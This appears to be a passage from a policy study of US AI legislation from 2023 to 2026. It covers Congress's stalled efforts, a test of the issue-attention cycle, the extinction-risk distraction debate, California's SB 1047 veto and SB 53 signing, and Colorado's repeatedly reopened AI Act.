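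The four senators' clearest goal was for federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They also supported a comprehensive data-privacy law and several existing bills, including one to give researchers access to computing power. They were much less definite about severe risks, and asked committees to work out when the government should require testing of a model before release. They also asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy.

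The House took longer. In February 2024 its leaders of both parties appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which published a report that December with 89 recommendations. The task force favored small steps, taken sector by sector through existing agencies. By then the 118th Congress had about two weeks left, so any bill based on the report would have to wait for the next Congress.

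Members of Congress introduced 171 AI bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Four AI bills passed both chambers in 2024. State legislatures passed 49 AI laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024.

These figures make Congress look a little worse than it was. Stanford HAI counts the annual defense bill as one bill, however many AI provisions it contains. Most bills on any subject also fail. The 118th Congress enacted fewer than 300 of roughly 16,000 bills, just under 2 percent, and AI bills did only somewhat worse. AI was unusual because senior members spent so much time on it without producing a major law.

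### Why attention did not become law

The most basic obstacle was that no bill had the support of most interested members. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had arrived before a solution was ready. The split between Altman and Montgomery in May 2023 remained unresolved a year later. The working group reported that experts had proposed several ways to decide which systems to regulate, some based on computing power or model size and others on how people use a system. It asked committees to consider another approach, based on what a system can do.

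Young told an interviewer in November 2023 that there had been less disagreement at the forums than he expected. But people can easily agree that government has some role, and disputes tend to appear once a bill is drafted. This happened at the seventh forum, because senators had already drafted the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. The actors' union endorsed its protections, but the Motion Picture Association withheld its support until the sponsors changed the draft to protect free speech.

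Committee jurisdictions were a second problem. The working group wrote that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee," and gave this as a reason for the forums. A leader can convene discussions across committees, but the committees still have to write and approve the bills. The Senate spent the fall of 2023 on a process outside the committees, then returned the subject to them with a roadmap the following spring that called for them to collaborate.

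Schumer had chosen to educate senators first. In his opening remarks at the first forum, he warned that it would be too late to act once AI had taken hold in society. The forums were meant to help Congress draft bills faster, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. Educating senators first was defensible, since many of them knew little about AI and a hasty licensing law could have been a bad one. But it used up most of the year in which the subject was newest and left the drafting for an election year.

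The House had no Speaker for three weeks in October 2023, and members spent much of the summer and fall of 2024 campaigning, which left less time to legislate. Bills on AI in elections had a fixed deadline, the November 2024 election. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that Congress needed to do "something fairly immediate, before the election," FedScoop reported. The Senate Rules Committee approved three such bills in May 2024. When Amy Klobuchar, the committee's chair, asked the Senate in July to pass election bills without a recorded vote, a Republican objected. Schumer would have needed to use floor time to overcome the objection, and he did not do so before November.

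Lack of time is only part of the explanation. In March 2024 a bill to force the sale of the video app TikTok passed the House eight days after it was introduced, and Congress enacted a version in April by adding it to a foreign-aid package. That bill had an agreed text, support from leaders in both parties and a larger bill to carry it. No general AI bill had any of these advantages, and technology bills without them were failing before ChatGPT. In *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*, Lenhart (2024) recalled how much advocacy had gone into bills on data protection and competition in the previous Congress. A House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 to 2 in July 2022, but it never got a floor vote.

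### Testing the issue-attention cycle on AI

Downs predicted that people first feel alarm and enthusiasm about a problem, then recognize the sacrifices needed to solve it, and then get bored. The first part of this pattern fits Congress's response to AI. Schumer's promise of quick action in 2023 is close to Downs's second stage, and the roadmap's statement that rules must not inhibit innovation looks like the start of the third. If the cycle had continued, interest in AI should have been falling by 2025 or 2026.

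| Measure | Before the surge | 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress (Stanford HAI) | 18 (2022) | 131 | 102 (2025) |
| AI laws passed by states (Stanford HAI for 2023, Stanford HAI otherwise) | fewer than 10 (2020) | 49 | 150 (2025) |
| Adults more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center (2026)) | 38% (December 2022) | 52% | 52% (June 2026) |
| Adults more excited than concerned (same surveys) | 15% | 10% | 9% |

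Congressional attention to AI fell somewhat after 2023 but stayed far above its old level. The number of witnesses fell 22 percent between 2023 and 2025, which are comparable because each was the first year of a new Congress. The 2025 total was still more than five times that of 2022. Mentions of AI in committee reports rose to 136 in the 118th Congress, 84 percent more than in the previous Congress, though the data end in 2024 and can't show whether they fell afterward. Attention may have dipped during the 2024 election year. In 2025 a frequent witness from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that AI activity in Congress was "heating up again," after testifying at three House hearings in three months.

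According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026), income from AI lobbying reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, and federal preemption of state AI laws was a dominant subject that year.

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose 14 points in the eight months after December 2022 and has since stayed between 50 and 52 percent. Some specific worries are still growing. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of workers who fear technology will make their job obsolete rose from 20 to 27 percent in a year. Neither question measures how much people think about AI unprompted or whether it affects their vote. Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, voters ranked the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the top issues, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*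 (Saad, 2026).

News coverage is harder to track over the whole period. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a study of English-language articles, most of them American, which found that coverage of generative AI spiked around major technical advances and policy debates. That pattern may explain why Downs's prediction has failed so far. Downs had in mind problems that stay much the same while the audience gets bored, but AI developers release something new every few months, and each release can restart the coverage. Downs also thought the cycle was most likely for problems that harm a minority, and more than a quarter of workers now fear for their own jobs.

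Interest in AI dipped a little in Congress, held steady among the public and by some measures rose again. The cycle has no timetable, so a decline in 2028 would still fit it. AI may also be too broad a subject for the test, since individual AI issues could each rise and fade while total interest stays high. Extinction risk may be one example. It was prominent in 2023 and took up little of the 2024 roadmap, but it came up again in April 2026, when members of a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI that "took a turn toward the existential," according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

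### Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The sharpest argument about crowding out in 2023 was among people who all wanted more scrutiny of AI companies. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru and several co-authors replied in a DAIR Institute statement that the real dangers were concrete and current, such as biased systems, lost jobs and disinformation. In May leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

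Critics claimed that speculation about the future uses up attention that present victims need. They also claimed that this suits AI companies, because a debate about hypothetical machines does not address their existing products. Some legislators accepted the first claim. The British House of Lords warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

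*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, defends the principle that the worse a possible outcome, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't show that such study takes nothing from other work. Another reply is that the two sets of problems overlap. Okezue Bell, president of the technology nonprofit Fidutam, told Miller that many people at the eighth forum thought dealing with near-term harms would help prevent long-term ones. A rule requiring developers to test models and report incidents could serve both purposes, but a ban on biased hiring software would do little about extinction.

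Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024. The experiments involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Depending on the study, all participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

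The headlines about existential risk worked as intended. On a five-point scale they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms:

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
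| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant (Study 2) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline (Study 2) | +0.11, not significant |

The significance tests correct for the large number of hypotheses, 69 across the three studies. Only one result supports the critics, the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact. It narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (adjusted p = 0.051), and Study 3 did not reproduce it. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from Study 3's p-value runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with a 0.42-point fall. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

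This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least for the next few minutes. It is much weaker evidence about Congress. A person can rate both dangers as very serious without giving anything up, but a committee that spends hearing time on one has less left for the other. The participants were also ordinary citizens, and public concern about an issue often poorly predicts how much attention legislators give it. Talk of extinction could therefore fill a committee chair's hearing schedule without changing voters' opinions.

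The known schedule gives the distraction claim only weak support. Schumer devoted one of nine forums to doomsday scenarios, and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The working group's roadmap contains far more about present harms and research funding than about AGI. A mid-2023 review of bills by the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics (2023) at George Washington University found that members were addressing both kinds of risk, in a "scattered" way. The privacy and competition bills had already stalled in 2022, so talk of extinction in 2023 cannot have stopped them the first time.

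House hearings suggest that subjects other than extinction competed with present harms for time. Between 2017 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, 20 witnesses at House AI hearings spoke on users' risks, rights and protections, compared with 49 on national security and defense and 36 on finance and economic policy. These figures cannot show how much time extinction took, because it has no category of its own and probably falls under general AI governance, which had 60 witnesses. But if another subject did keep present harms off the House's agenda, competition with China is at least as plausible a candidate as extinction.

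## California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024, while the US Senate's working group was still preparing its roadmap, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the kind of bill that Congress had not managed to agree on. It addressed the risk that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, might help cause a catastrophe. The bill passed both houses, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker successor, SB 53. The reasons for the different outcome lie mostly with the governor, since the final votes in the state Senate were almost identical, at 30 to 9 in 2024 and 29 to 8 in 2025.

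### Easy votes, February to July 2024

In the California legislature, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the outside groups that propose it and help write it are its sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which worried about the market power of large technology companies. Their help to Wiener, the bill's author, was close to what Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy.

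The early text of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or likely to perform as well as one that was, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the first hearing. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. It had to certify that decision under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that couldn't rule out these capabilities had to put safeguards in place, including a way to shut the model down.

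Nine business associations registered opposition before that hearing, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and TechNet. They told the committee that federal agencies were already writing standards and that a separate California law would confuse developers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies. This ordinary committee lobbying changed few votes. FastDemocracy's record of the bill's progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists committee votes of 9 to 0, 11 to 0 and 5 to 0, and a Senate floor vote of 32 to 1 on May 21.

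The bill became a public controversy in June, when startup founders and investors began to campaign against it. Many feared that it would make developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, responsible for what strangers did with those models. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used part of their analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), to correct "misconception". They explained that the bill did not create a licensing system, applied only to models costing more than $100 million in computing power to train, and did not require anyone to build a kill switch into models that other people downloaded. The committee passed the bill 8 to 0 on June 18, and the Assembly's judiciary committee passed it 9 to 1 on July 2.

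### August 2024: the suspense file and the last two weeks

SB 1047 would have cost the state money, so it went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file on August 7. The threshold for sending a bill there is roughly $150,000 a year, low enough to include most bills that would create an office or give a department new work. An earlier bill to set up a state Office of Artificial Intelligence had died in the Senate's suspense file.

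Opponents used the following week to reach people beyond the committee. CalChamber (2024) listed a commentary in *Fortune* by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; a letter from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee; and a letter from academics at Stanford, the University of Southern California and seven University of California campuses. Democratic legislators and a Democratic governor had reason to listen to Li and Lofgren, though neither had a vote in Sacramento.

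Both appropriations committees settled their suspense files on August 15. The results published by the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2024) give each bill a line or two. One on recycling electric-car batteries passed with amendments, for example, and another on plastic-recycling petitions stopped there. SB 1047 passed by 11 to 3, with amendments that Wiener had accepted. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund:

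- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. An existing agency took over its main tasks, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.
- Developers no longer faced perjury charges for false statements, and civil penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen.
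- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on modifying an existing model had no duties under the bill.

The AI company Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes Wiener as saying that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic wanted but addressed its "core concerns". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should set the rules.

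Opposition continued after the amendments. On the day of the suspense hearing, Lofgren and seven other Democrats from California's congressional delegation asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called it "more harmful than helpful" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9. The bill was weaker than the version the Senate had passed in May, but senators had since heard from many more of its critics, and the number voting no rose from one to nine.

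### A month for hundreds of bills

California's Legislature has to finish by August 31 in even-numbered years and in mid-September in odd-numbered ones, and its other deadlines follow from that date. Bills leave the suspense files about two weeks before the end, so both chambers take most of their important votes in those two weeks, often on newly amended text. The governor has a month to decide on bills that pass at the end of the session, but only 12 days for earlier ones, which become law if the governor doesn't act.

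Governor Newsom signed 1,017 bills and vetoed 189 (about 16 percent) in 2024, then signed 794 and vetoed 123 (about 13 percent) in 2025. Even if only half of the 2024 bills had arrived at the end of the session, his office would have had to decide about 20 a day for a month. Staff prepare the decisions, and most bills need little of the governor's own time, but a contested bill needs a lot. Once that bill reaches his desk, everyone who cares about it has one person to persuade instead of 120 legislators.

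SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom on September 9. Elon Musk had already endorsed it, and actors and writers published a letter urging Newsom to sign. At a Salesforce conference on September 17, Newsom said that he had 38 AI bills to decide on, that this one took up an outsized share of public discussion, and that he could not solve for everything. He vetoed the bill on September 29, a day before the deadline.

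In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. He also noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI. With that record, he could veto the most controversial AI bill without appearing to neglect the subject.

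Overriding the veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had received 30 votes in the Senate but 48 in the Assembly, where the 15 members who had not voted could have made up the difference. The Legislature did not try, and it has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

### The working group and the return of the bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state decide how to regulate frontier models. Li, who had just campaigned against SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court.

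The group published its final report on June 17, 2025, and did not endorse any bill. Its central recommendation was transparency, on the principle of "trust but verify." Developers know more than anyone about what their models can do, so the group wanted them to disclose their safety practices and risk assessments. It compared nondisclosure to the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about smoking. It also recommended a system for reporting serious incidents, legal protection for employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and outside evaluation.

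Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group finished its work. The version the Senate passed 37 to 0 in May protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but did not require developers to publish safety plans. Wiener added that requirement in July. The unanimous vote is therefore no evidence that senators supported the eventual law.

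Wiener made his last amendments to the bill on September 5, the privacy committee held another hearing on September 11, the Assembly passed the bill on September 12, and the Senate accepted the new text on September 13. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. It also listed what Wiener had given up since the committee's previous vote. The bill no longer required independent audits from 2030, the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the full set of duties now began at $500 million in annual revenue instead of $100 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

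The final texts differ as follows. The left-hand column describes the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as it went to the governor.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; full duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; write and follow a safety protocol; be able to shut the model down | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model |
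| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Not prohibited |
| Severe harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage from certain causes | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
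| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent for later violations; damages also possible | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency, with the new board's approval | The Legislature, on a department's advice |

A first violation involving the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered could have cost a developer $10 million, and a later one $30 million. The bills differ more in what they punish. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued in court that a company's precautions were not good enough. SB 53 lets each large developer decide which precautions to take and penalizes it for hiding them, misdescribing them or failing to follow them. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document even if nobody has been harmed. After the August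 amendments, most of SB 1047's penalties depended on harm or an imminent threat.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom probably signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 mainly because SB 53 requires less of companies. That does not fit the reason he gave for the veto, because SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and its revenue test makes it concentrate even more on the biggest developers. If his objection to SB 1047 had been a firm condition, SB 53 would have failed it too. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which opposed SB 53, complained that it overlooked small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. They quoted the governor's working group, which had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size.

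Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after the August 2024 amendments narrowed it by removing the new regulatory division and most penalties for violations that caused no harm. The amended bill kept the general duty of care and the ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 has neither, which suggests that these provisions mattered most.

A year of prior attention may also have made the subject easier for legislators to handle. In June 2024, committee staff had to explain what SB 1047 would not do. By the summer of 2025, legislators had the working group's report, a defeated bill to compare with the new one, and an author who knew the objections. But SB 53's easy early votes are weak evidence that this helped, because SB 1047 had also passed its first committees unanimously. Familiarity was not enough to pass AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. It was Assemblymember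 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's third attempt in three years at a similar law, and it stalled again.

The extra year probably mattered more in the governor's office than in the Legislature. Newsom had three weeks to consider SB 1047 among hundreds of other bills, whereas the working group spent about nine months on the subject at his request. The Secure AI Project and its allies, who supported SB 53, then matched each recommendation in the working group's report to a provision of the bill, in a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). An aide could check the bill against advice the governor had commissioned, which is much less work than judging a new theory of AI risk.

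Companies had also changed their positions by then. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes. After the signing, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased," though neither had openly championed it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). But their trade associations, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, asked Newsom for a veto. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists nine organizations that opposed the bill outright or unless Wiener amended it, the same number as in April 2024, with five organizations on both lists. SB 53 did not face the kind of opposition from prominent researchers, startup founders and members of Congress that SB 1047 had.

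These company positions are hard to treat as a separate cause because they were partly a response to the bill's text. In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and added that the bill would formalize what it and its main competitors already did. Such a law requires little new from the leading companies and prevents a rival from quietly dropping its safety program. Wiener had to weaken the bill before Anthropic would support it, so the text mattered more than the endorsement.

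In the summer of 2025 Congress came close to blocking state AI laws, which may also have helped. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this pressure encouraged several Democratic-led states to pass strong AI laws of their own. When announcing the signing, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as filling a gap that the federal government had left (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

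### Did the other AI bills of 2025 compete with SB 53?

SB 53 received more legislative attention than the small number of AI safety bills would suggest. By the fall of 2025, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had counted 1,102 AI bills across the country. Only a dozen concerned AI safety in Wiener's sense, compared with 320 on deepfakes. Two of the dozen, SB 53 and a similar act in New York, became law. That rate of about 17 percent is slightly higher than the 12 percent that MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives for all state AI bills in 2025, but a dozen bills are too few for the difference to mean much.

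Inside California, four other prominent AI bills were moving through the Legislature at the same time.

| Bill | Main provisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI and have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts | Signed October 13 |
| AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for children if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other harms | Vetoed October 13 |
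| SB 7 | Notice and human review when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers | Vetoed October 13 |
| AB 1018 | Testing, notice and a right of appeal for automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | Held over until 2026 |

The five bills could easily have competed for legislators' attention. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064 and AB 1018, also chaired the Assembly committee that heard SB 53, and all five bills needed floor time or final negotiations in early September. The public saw chatbots as the most urgent issue because of lawsuits by the families of young people who had died by suicide. One California family sued OpenAI less than three weeks before the session ended. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) attributes legislators' heightened interest in chatbots to such cases.

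Even so, there is little sign that any of these bills displaced another. Bauer-Kahan gave SB 53 an extra hearing in the busiest week of the year, and three of the other four bills reached the governor. The exception, AB 1018, fits a national pattern. Brennen and colleagues found that all of the dozens of comprehensive algorithmic discrimination bills introduced in 2025 failed, and those bills failed in states where they were not competing with SB 53. Newsom attributed his two vetoes to the bills' content, saying that AB 1064 might end up keeping minors off chatbots altogether and that SB 7 was too broad.

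The campaigns also shared supporters. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, and the state labor federation, which sponsored SB 7, both supported SB 53. Signing a letter about frontier models took little effort and did not require them to give up their own priorities. Few of the groups that registered support for SB 1047 in April 2024 came from the children's advocacy or labor movements.

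AI bills more plausibly compete for the governor's approval than for legislators' time. In 2024 Newsom justified his veto of SB 1047 partly by pointing to the AI bills he had already signed. In 2025 he signed the milder chatbot bill and vetoed the stricter one on the same day. A governor who wants to look both protective and friendly to business may be willing to sign only a limited number of strict AI laws a year, even if his staff have time to review more. Signing SB 53 could have made Newsom less willing to sign AB 1064 and SB 7 two weeks later, but nothing he has said in public confirms this.

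The other bills may instead have helped SB 53 by drawing opposition away from it. Companies whose chatbots children use had more to fear from AB 1064 than from SB 53's requirement to publish safety plans, which most of them already did. In late September, while SB 53 was still awaiting a signature, Tech Policy Press ran an article about a "lobbying frenzy" over the companion-chatbot bills. But CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet sent the Assembly a detailed five-part critique of SB 53 within six days of the final amendments, so the main trade groups were not too busy to fight it. The question cannot be settled from California's lobbying disclosures, because employers must report which bills they lobbied on and their total spending, but not how much they spent on each bill.

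## Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 and reopened in 2025 and 2026

In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, which closely resembled AB 1018, the California bill on automated decisions that stalled in 2025. The Colorado law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In the two years after it was signed, legislators reopened it three times. They first failed to change it, then postponed it, and finally replaced it before any company had to comply.

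### What the 2024 law required

The act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system treats people unfairly because of a trait such as race, age or disability. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make, or play a substantial part in, decisions about matters such as jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance or health care.

Developers, which build or substantially modify high-risk AI systems, and deployers, which use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the steps that give a company a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court assumes the company took reasonable care unless someone proves otherwise. Developers had to give deployers documentation, publish a summary of their high-risk systems, and tell the attorney general about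 likely discrimination within 90 days of discovering it.

Deployers had more duties, including a risk-management program, an impact assessment and a yearly review of each system. They also had to tell people when AI was helping to make decisions about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

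The legislature passed the act in four weeks. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, introduced the bill on April 10, and the House received it on May 3, with five days of the session left. The House passed it 41 to 22 on the last day, and the Senate accepted the House's changes 28 to 7.

### Why the start date brought everyone back

Governor Polis signed the bill "with reservations". In a letter quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. He also hoped it would push Congress toward a national approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The delayed start date, usually meant to give companies time to prepare and agencies time to write rules, also let Polis approve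 a bill he might otherwise have vetoed.

Opponents took up the offer within a week. In a letter dated May 24, business groups told Polis that the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained unaddressed (AFSA, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024). In June, the governor, the attorney general and the law's sponsors called for changes too (Simon, *Colorado’s AI Act*).

People who dislike a law already in force have to persuade a committee chair or chamber leader that it deserves more of the legislature's time. A future start date makes this much easier, because legislators who want changes know they must act before businesses face fines. The pressure was greater in Colorado because its regular session runs from January to May, so the act's start date left legislators one full session, in 2025, and the first 18 days of the next.

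In each of the three rounds, the main bill to change the act arrived less than two weeks before the legislature adjourned.

| Bill | Introduced | Days before adjournment | Result | Start date afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 25-318 | About April 28, 2025 | 9 | Killed in committee, 5–2 | February 1, 2026 |
| SB 25B-004 | August 21, 2025 | 5 | Passed, House 48–14, Senate 29–3 | June 30, 2026 |
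| SB 26-189 | May 1, 2026 | 12 | Passed, House 57–6, Senate 34–1 | January 1, 2027 |

### May 2025: a failed repair and a lost bill

After the 2024 session, Rodriguez chaired a task force of legislators, companies and consumer advocates, which agreed on little. SB 25-318 was his own attempt to amend the act. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s Historic AI Law Survives Without Delay (So Far)* (2025), the bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It would also have exempted many more small companies from disclosures and delayed many requirements until January 2027, but it would have kept impact assessments.

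Nobody testified in favor of SB25-318. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists five witnesses against it, from the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Three other trade groups wanted amendments, and the state labor federation, the Colorado AFL-CIO, was neutral. The federation's lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, told the committee, "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted." One technology executive who had served on the task force called the bill "last-minute" and "poorly executed", and companies had had only a week to read it.

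Rodriguez came to the hearing planning to move the law's start date to April 14, 2026. KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) reported that he asked the committee to kill the bill when the technology association still objected. That afternoon, when it was already too late for a new bill, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, Denver's mayor and three Democratic members of Congress asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027.

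The next night, House Democrats tried to add the delay to SB 322, a technical bill about the attorney general's office. Representative William Lindstedt made the motion with about 25 hours of the session left. The House had to pass the bill by midnight to leave time for the remaining votes, so Majority Leader Monica Duran limited debate to an hour. But members refused her request for a quick vote, and Representative Brianna Titone, who had helped sponsor the 2024 law, talked until midnight. SB 322 also died, according to Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025).

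This is unusually direct evidence of crowding out. A bill with its own sponsors and purpose failed that night because the fight over AI took the time it needed. The episode also shows the advantage of defending existing law, as the study of 98 Washington issues would predict. Titone could defend the law without a majority, as long as she had enough to say to fill the rest of the evening.

### August 2025: a special session called over the budget

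Colorado's governor can call the legislature back and limit its business to subjects he chooses, and no chair or chamber leader can block him. Polis then called it back for August 21 to close a budget gap of about $750 million, most of it caused by federal tax changes, and added the AI law to the agenda. *Executive Order D 2025 009* (Colorado Governor's Office, 2025) described the law's implementation as "impending and costly".

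The budget argument for delaying the law was weak. Colorado Legislative Council Staff found in *SB 25B-004* (2025) that a delay would save the state nothing in its current budget or the next two. The legislature had funded only half a position to implement the law. That position was in the courts, which had asked for seven. Agencies could have asked for more money later, so the law might still have cost the state something. The staff also noted that agencies disagreed about which of their computer systems the law covered.

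Rodriguez had not wanted the subject on the list. "We shouldn't be focusing on this in special session," he said the week before, adding that he had planned to work on it over the summer and be ready in January. As majority leader, he normally had a large say in what his chamber considered. Legislators could still have refused to pass anything, but the existing law would then have taken effect in February, which the governor, the attorney general and much of the business community were trying to prevent.

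Members introduced four AI bills. On the first day, a committee rejected full repeal by a vote of 3 to 2. An industry-backed House bill was soon reduced to a delay until October 2026. Rodriguez's SB 4, which would have replaced the 2024 law with simpler disclosure rules, passed two Senate committees, each by a vote of 4 to 3. Simon, citing an analysis by Axios Denver, writes that more than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence that one bill.

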